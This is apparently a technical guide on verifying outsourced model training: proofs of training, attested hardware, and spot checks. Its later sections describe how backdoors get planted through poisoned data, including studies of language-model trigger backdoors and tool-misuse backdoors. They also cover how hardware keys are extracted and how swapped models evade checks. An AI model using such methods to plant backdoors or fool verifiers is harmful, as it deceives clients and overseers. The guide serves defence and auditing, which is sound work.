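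1. The trainer sends g(x) = 2 + 7x, which should equal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5. Since g(5) = 37, f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) should be 37.
3. The trainer sends h(y) = 11 + 15y, which should equal f(5, y). The checker confirms that 11 + 26 = 37.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 4, and calculates f(5, 4) itself. The result is 71, the same as h(4).

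If the trainer had claimed 12, it would have had to send a different line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line would almost certainly give a wrong value at the checker's random point, and the trainer would then have to defend another false claim. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

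To check that C is the product of two matrices A and B, the checker picks random points u and v and asks for a sumcheck of

C̃(u, v) = Σ Ã(u, w) · B̃(w, v), summed over w

Here Ã is a polynomial that matches A at every entry and also has values at the points in between. For 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, the sum has 1,024 terms and takes ten rounds, whereas multiplying the matrices directly takes about a billion products. At the end, the checker needs one value from each polynomial. The trainer's earlier commitment to the matrices lets it reveal individual values of these polynomials and prove them correct.

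The trainer can also derive the random challenges by hashing the messages so far, so the proof doesn't require a live exchange with a verifier. Anyone can then check the finished proof.

### Why rounding and non-linear functions cost more

A network also has functions that are neither additions nor multiplications. One of the most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the trainer supply two extra values for every ReLU input z: its absolute value a and a number s, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. The proof then has to show that

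z = a · (2s − 1), output = a · s, and correction passed back = correction received · s

If z is −3, then a is 3 and s is 0. The first equation gives 3 · (−1) = −3, and the other two give zero. The equations use only arithmetic, but the trainer has to commit to extra values for every ReLU in every layer at every step and prove that each value is in its permitted range.

Other functions need lookup tables. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025; later renamed VeriLoRA) proves the exponentials in a language model by splitting each input into five parts and looking each part up in a table of 65,536 entries. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the trainer multiplies the five results. The trainer must also prove that every value it used was in the table.

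Rounding also takes a lot of computation to prove, for a similar reason. Sun and colleagues represent a fraction as a whole number by multiplying it by 65,536. The product of two such numbers contains that factor twice, so the trainer has to divide by 65,536, drop the remainder and prove that it did so correctly. Networks normally train with floating-point numbers, which round differently, so the company has to order a fixed-point version of the training if it wants the proof to apply to its model. But whole-number arithmetic also means the checker doesn't have to allow for differences between honest runs.

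### Combining the steps of a run

If each of 100,000 training steps had its own proof, the company would have to check 100,000 proofs. Sun and colleagues reduce the work by stacking matching calculations from many steps and proving the whole stack at once. This works because the trainer has already committed to the values that connect one layer or step to the next, so the proof doesn't have to follow the order of training. For a network with 10 million weights and batches of 64 images, stacking 1,024 steps cut the average proving time per step from 49 seconds to 0.86 seconds, and the checking time from 46 seconds to 0.19 seconds.

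*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that uses recursive proofs. After each training step, Kaizen produces a proof that the step was correct and that the proof for all the earlier steps was valid. Each new proof replaces the previous one, so the client only has to check the last. That proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the run was.

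### What researchers have proved so far

| System | What it proved | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Training of a logistic regression on 262,144 records | About an hour to process the data, then under 10 minutes | About half a minute |
| zkDL, 2023 | One step of a simple 10-million-weight network, 64 images | 0.86 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
| Kaizen, 2024 | One step of a 10-million-weight image network, 16 images | 15 minutes | 130 milliseconds for the whole run |
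| zkLoRA, 2025 | One fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-weight language model, one example | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 3.7 seconds |

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny model, a logistic regression with 1,024 input features. A logistic regression gives a yes-or-no prediction from a weighted sum. But the dataset was 4 gigabytes, and the method processes it as a stream, so the prover's memory doesn't have to grow with the size of the training computation. The hour of data processing doesn't depend on the model, so a trainer could presumably reuse the result for another model trained on the same records.

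Later papers give two different proving times for Kaizen because the figure changed between versions of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. The first version, from February 2024, reported 22 minutes per step, the figure Srivastava and colleagues quote, and the current version reports 15. At 15 minutes per step, proving the road-sign company's 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. Each step would probably take longer than that, because the company uses batches of 100 photographs and the test used batches of 16.

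zkDL looks about a thousand times faster, but it proved a much simpler kind of network, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, rather than the convolutional kind usual for images. Its proofs also grow with the length of the run. At 0.19 seconds per step, checking 100,000 steps would take more than five hours. By a common rule of thumb, one training step for this network takes about 6 × 10 million × 64, or 3.8 billion, operations, which an ordinary desktop processor can probably do in less than 0.19 seconds. A client with its own copy of the data might therefore finish sooner by repeating the training. The proof is more useful to somebody who isn't allowed to see the data or the weights.

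zkLoRA handles much larger models because fine-tuning of this kind freezes the original weights and trains only small added tables. The trainer still has to prove the calculation through the whole frozen model, in both directions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts proving time for such a step at two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. These appear to be zkLoRA's own figures without the time for commitments, which Liao and colleagues say takes up most of the wait. With commitments included, the largest model needed about 13 minutes for one example. One pass over 500 examples would take 4.6 days to prove and half an hour to check, and the commitments would fill about 116 gigabytes.

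*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that cryptographic proof systems typically have an overhead of a thousand times or more, because they add computationally intensive cryptographic operations to every elementary step of the computation. If the cost in dollars rose by the same factor, a proof for the road-sign company's $10,000 training job would cost about $10 million. Replaying the whole job on the same type of GPU would cost about another $10,000.

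### Proving the score instead of the training

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by leaving the training out of the proof. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves what score the committed model gets on them. The amount of computation no longer depends on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check.

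This is a held-out test with a guarantee that nobody faked the result, although the paper's title calls it a proof of training. The guarantee would help a client whose model stays on the provider's computers, since the provider couldn't swap in a better model for the test. A backdoored model would still pass. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the model in use.

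### The proposal for frontier models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) is about verifying the largest training runs, such as that of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Its purpose is to help governments enforce rules on such runs, but a client could use the same kind of evidence.

The trainer would commit to the data, starting weights and training specification in advance. During training, its GPUs would hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, and devices outside the trainer's control would hash the messages between machines. Without those devices, a trainer could invent consistent records of a run that never happened. The auditor would later pick a step and some random entries from its calculations. The trainer would rerun that step from stored weights and prove that the entries were correct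 and matched the earlier hashes.

The proof system would check the floating-point operations the GPUs performed, including the rounding, so the trainer wouldn't have to switch to fixed-point training. Each multiplication and addition would take about 90 arithmetic constraints. The total would stay manageable because the trainer would prove only a sample.

| | Measured | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from exactly repeatable training | 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs | The same range at 405 billion weights |
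| Slowdown from hashing | 1.6% to 3.3% with a basic program | 0.5% to 1.5% with a better one |
| Size of the combined proof | – | About 200 kilobytes |
| Working proof of concept | – | Within about 36 months |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues only require results to match on the same hardware, so repeatability causes a far smaller slowdown than the five- to sevenfold one in Gensyn's Open-1B run. Even so, one common way of splitting a model across GPUs currently loses 64% to 89% of its communication speed when made repeatable.

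The design has the weaknesses of other spot checks. With 4,605 random entries, the auditor would almost certainly notice if at least 1% of the entries were wrong. If only one in a million was wrong, the chance of noticing would be about 0.5%, even if the auditor had picked the right step.

The proof system doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and say that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of corrections to the weights, for even a million weights. That seems to conflict with the results of zkDL and Kaizen, which both covered 10 million weights. They may mean a proof of the floating-point version, which neither system provides. They call the proof system the riskiest part of their plan and say that failure to build it could force them to redesign the plan.

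### How a processor vouches for a training job

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor contains a secret signing key, and its manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. The process of checking what runs inside is called attestation. For the road-sign order, it could work like this:

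1. The company prepares the complete training program, with its libraries and settings, and calculates its hash.
2. The trainer loads the program into the protected area, and the processor hashes what it has loaded.
3. The company sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the program's hash and a fresh encryption key.
4. The company checks the signature, the certificate and the hash. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one. The company then encrypts its photographs and seed with the key from the report and sends them.
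5. The program trains the model and requests a second signed report, which contains the hashes of the data, the starting weights and the final weights.
6. The company compares the last hash with that of the file it receives.

Training usually runs on a GPU, so the GPU has to produce its own signed report, and the protected program has to check that report before sending the GPU any data. The CPU and GPU also have to encrypt the data they exchange.

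The second report links the delivered weights to a particular program and dataset. A proof of training supports nearly the same claim. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that protected hardware can also keep the program, inputs and results confidential. That would suit the hospital that can't share patient records with a second trainer. As with Training Witnesses, the company still has to read the training code.

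The same method can support other claims about a model. Laminator, a system that Su and colleagues cite, produces signed statements about a model's properties, such as its training dataset or its accuracy on a certain test. A buyer can check the signature instead of relying on the seller's description.

Srivastava and colleagues note that training in this protected mode is slower on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU that supports it. But the job runs at full scale on ordinary training hardware, without a thousandfold overhead and without dividing the model into blocks as AFTUNE does.

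### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation depends on the signing key staying secret. A trainer with the key could use an unprotected machine to sign a report for a program it never ran. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU.

Two attacks published in 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors. Both required physical access to the server. The researchers placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory, and worked out the keys from the encrypted traffic. With the keys from TEE.fail, they could also make unprotected jobs on NVIDIA GPUs appear protected.

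Physical access is hard for an outside hacker to get, but the machine's owner already has it. A large cloud company can keep most of its employees away from its servers, so attestation there protects well against remote intruders and disloyal employees who can't enter the building. Attestation is much weaker evidence when the client suspects the company itself, or when the machine is in a stranger's home.

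Some attacks target the isolation between programs instead of the key. Su and colleagues cite recent research showing that AI jobs in trusted hardware still face risks from the processor's internal workings and from the host machine. If an attacker only learned about the data this way, confidentiality would be broken, but the company would still get the model it ordered. An attacker who could change values inside the protected area would also make the final report misleading.

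Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few companies make this hardware, which would be a problem for an agreement between governments that distrust one another's suppliers. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

### Which evidence to ask for

| Evidence | What the client has to trust | What it can cover now |
|---|---|---|
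| Proof of a full training run | Cryptographic assumptions, and software that translates the training into arithmetic correctly | Logistic regression, and short runs of networks with about 10 million weights |
| Proof of fine-tuning | The same | Models of up to 13 billion weights, for perhaps a few hundred examples |
| Sampled proofs of frontier training | The same, plus the devices that record network traffic | Nothing yet |
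| Attested hardware | The chip's maker, the secrecy of its keys, the isolation, and whoever has physical access | Any model that fits on the provider's protected machines |

A proof makes little sense for the road-sign company, which can show its data to an auditor who replays the entire run for a tiny fraction of the price. Attested hardware is a reasonable addition if the trainer is an established cloud provider, since it covers every step and costs little. The company should still require repeatable training and keep the checkpoints, so that an auditor can replay the run if somebody later extracts the keys for that type of chip.

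## What a verified run does not rule out

Suppose an auditor replays all 100 intervals of the road-sign job and every one matches. The company then knows that

final weights = Train(starting weights, photographs, code, settings, seed)

with exactly the inputs in its order. Whether the final weights contain a backdoor is a separate matter. If one of the inputs was bad, honest training can produce a backdoored model without a single error in the arithmetic.

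Cryptographic proofs of training have the same limit. In *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models made of many decision trees, the proof guarantees that whoever produced it knows a dataset and a model that the agreed algorithm produces from that dataset. The proof does not restrict what the dataset contains. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) acknowledges that its proofs don't protect against data poisoning, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

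### Poisoned data in an honest run

Suppose the company bought some of its 60,000 photographs from a supplier, and one of the supplier's employees put yellow stickers on 300 stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. If the company divides its photographs at random, about 250 of the mislabelled ones go to the trainer. The trainer loads the files the company sent, so the replay matches, but any other honest trainer would have returned the same weights with the same backdoor.

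The other 50 or so end up among the company's 10,000 reserved photographs, also with the wrong label. The backdoored model is therefore scored as correct on the held-out test when it reads those stop signs as speed limits. A clean model would lose half a percentage point for reading them correctly.

An attacker may not need many poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. These documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. The attack failed with 100 documents.

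The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor probably depends on the behaviour it is meant to cause. In the 161 fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall* (2026), a backdoor that made a model misuse its tools never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but regularly did with about 1,000 or more. The result depended on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

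The company might try to screen its suppliers by training a small model on each one's data and testing it for odd behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where this would fail. They told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

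Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists always combine the number task with the name, so training can't separate the two and mostly links German to the task. The ordinary lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q · n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent training's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, L is about 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% with the 100,000 clean ones, if q is 1.

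The result was less dramatic for images. Clarke and colleagues took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and labelled them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits raised the share of other patched digits, those outside 0 to 4, that the network read as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%. But the patch worked almost every time on 0 to 4 even without the clean digits, so a tester who tried patched images of those digits would have found the backdoor. Most of the team's experiments used two small language models, and nobody has tested the effect in larger ones.

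To check a supplier, the company could train one model on the combined data and another on the same data without that supplier's photographs, then compare the two. It could also search for features that appear in only one supplier's photographs, since a trigger must distinguish the poisoned examples from the rest.

It should also commit to the data as early as possible. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a Merkle tree that covers every example's label and files, which the trainer checks before loading any data. This catches labels changed after the commitment, but the supplier's employee acted before it. A signature from the supplier wouldn't help either, because it would only show where the data came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* similarly notes that software can confirm that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

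### A starting checkpoint from somebody else

The company may want to start from a network that already recognises everyday objects, because it would then need fewer photographs of signs. Its order would include the hash of the downloaded file, and the auditor would check every training step from there. If the file already had a backdoor, a correctly executed run would still pass the audit, and the backdoor might remain, because some backdoors survive later training. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps and found that the attack weakened only slowly, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

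*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which is about AI systems that write software, recommends signing and recording model weights so that users can verify which checkpoint they are running. That would stop somebody from swapping the file on a download site, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor already in the weights when the publisher signed them. AFTUNE, the auditing system for hosted models by Jin and colleagues, has the same gap because it treats the provider's published hash of the base model as a trusted starting point.

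A better check is to also have a verified run for the base model, ending in the same hash that the company's run starts from. The chain of runs would have to go back to random weights, and somebody would have to examine the data at each stage. Records like those of Liu and Sharma could help, since they are meant to show that a run did not use particular data, such as a collection later found to be poisoned. Very few published models come with anything of this kind, though Gensyn's Open-1B, whose training others can replay, is an exception.

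Without such a chain, the company can start from random weights or scan and clean the base model, though scanning and cleaning have limits. Starting from random weights is probably affordable for a road-sign classifier but usually isn't for a large language model.

### Training code written by the trainer

A client that hires a trainer for its expertise may let the trainer write the training program. That program could contain a hidden objective, an architecture with a built-in backdoor, or random numbers that conceal a backdoor, and every replayed step would still match.

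*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that whoever trains a model sign a record of how they did it. The record covers much the same items as an order for a repeatable run, plus a checksum of the training logs. The signature also covers the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach the record to a different file. Someone would still have to read the training code to check it for a backdoor, though the company would know exactly which code to read.

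The company should hire an independent engineer to review the training code before training starts. The review is much easier if the trainer uses unmodified public libraries and writes only a short script of its own, because the engineer can compare the libraries with their published copies and concentrate on the script. The company should also set the random seed and read the network's definition.

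A verified run gives the company even less assurance if the trainer also supplies the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the dataset is authentic and excludes attacks in which the provider forges or freely chooses the data. It says existing proofs of training also assume an authentic dataset.

### Delivering a different model

Even if all the inputs were clean, the trainer could verify one model and deliver another. The company can rule this out in seconds by hashing the delivered weights and comparing the result with the final hash in the verified record. It should repeat the check whenever it copies the model to a car, and the car's software can do the same each time it loads the file. Converting the model for a particular chip changes the hash, so the company should record the new hash when it converts the model.

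This is no longer enough if somebody else runs the model. A server can store the right file and answer queries with another.

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) addresses this problem for a client that has the weights but wants a cloud server to do the computing. The client sends a batch of inputs, and the server returns the results with an interactive proof based on the sumcheck protocol. The proof starts at the output, and each stage reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer before it. The client checks the weights involved at each stage against its own copy. The last claim is about the input, which the client also has and can check directly.

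The chance that a false result passes is at most

3 · b · (total number of neurons) / p

where b is the number of inputs in the batch and p is the large prime at which the arithmetic wraps around. For 1,000 images, 3,000 neurons and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, this is about 4 in a trillion. In the team's tests, checking took the client between an eighth and an eightieth of the time needed to run the network. The server did less than 5% extra work, and the two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes.

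The overhead is this low only for networks in which every neuron outside the last layer squares its input instead of using a function such as ReLU, so the road-sign company couldn't use an ordinary ResNet-50. Ghodsi and colleagues point out that their method can't catch the model's own mistakes. If a backdoored network classifies a stickered stop sign as a speed limit, the server can still prove that it computed this answer correctly.

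### When the client cannot hold the weights

A client of a hosted model does not receive the model file, so it needs a commitment to the final weights and evidence that each answer came from those weights. The commitment has to come from the verified run.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a cheap way to produce the second:

1. The provider answers the query and commits to the output of every neuron along the way.
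2. The client picks a random path through the network, from one output neuron back to the input, with one neuron in each layer.
3. The provider reveals the weights and inputs of the neurons on the path, with proofs that they match the two commitments.
4. The client recalculates each neuron on the path and rejects the answer if any value is wrong.

Checking a path always covers the later layers and ends at an input the client knows. The team first considered checking single neurons at random, but that could easily miss a substitution because different models often behave similarly in their early layers.

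The team compared its method with zkLLM, which proves every step of the computation, on one query to Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights.

| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra time | 388 seconds | About 6 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kilobytes | About 3.4 megabytes |
| Client's checking time | 2.4 seconds | 12 milliseconds |

In the tests, the path check distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version. The team also tried to forge records that would pass, but all of the roughly 3.5 million path checks on the forgeries showed clear discrepancies.

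An attacker who can falsify a single neuron is much more likely to escape detection. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including the false one. The client would need to check about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching it. If each path took 3.4 megabytes, the proof would total about 40 gigabytes.

The formal guarantee also assumes that the substitute model gives substantially different answers to typical queries. A copy of the verified model with a backdoor added would answer those queries much as the original does. Checking its answer to a triggered query might well expose the swap, but the client doesn't know which query that will be, so it would have to check every answer it relies on. Random checks would mostly sample ordinary answers.

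Clients who use a hosted model can also use AFTUNE, whose protected hardware can recalculate blocks of a query's computation as well as blocks of the training run.

### Who gets to see the data and the weights

Most of these checks require someone to give up some privacy. An auditor or second trainer sees all the data and the weights, and even a referee may have to inspect a batch or part of a checkpoint. The path check reveals weights to the client, perhaps 3 megabytes per check before compression. Llama-2-7B is about 14 gigabytes, so a client would need at least 4,500 checks to copy it all, which isn't many for a busy service. The team suggests proving the values on the path in zero knowledge instead, but has not built this.

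Liang and colleagues assume that even an auditor that reports its results honestly may try to recover the weights or the private training data from what it sees during the audit, and their proofs are designed to prevent this. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs still reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the checker has to know which computation the proof covers.

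Privacy also makes the further checks in this section harder, since nobody can search a hidden dataset for stickers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* offers a partial solution. The trainer commits to its data and weights, the client sends a question written as a program, and the trainer returns the program's output with a proof that it is correct. The client could ask how many photographs came from a certain supplier, but it would only know to ask how many stop signs have a yellow square on them if it already suspected yellow squares.

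The provider of a closed model may refuse to show an auditor its weights, pay to record its runs or explain how it trained the base model. A client that needs such evidence may have to choose a model whose weights it can download.
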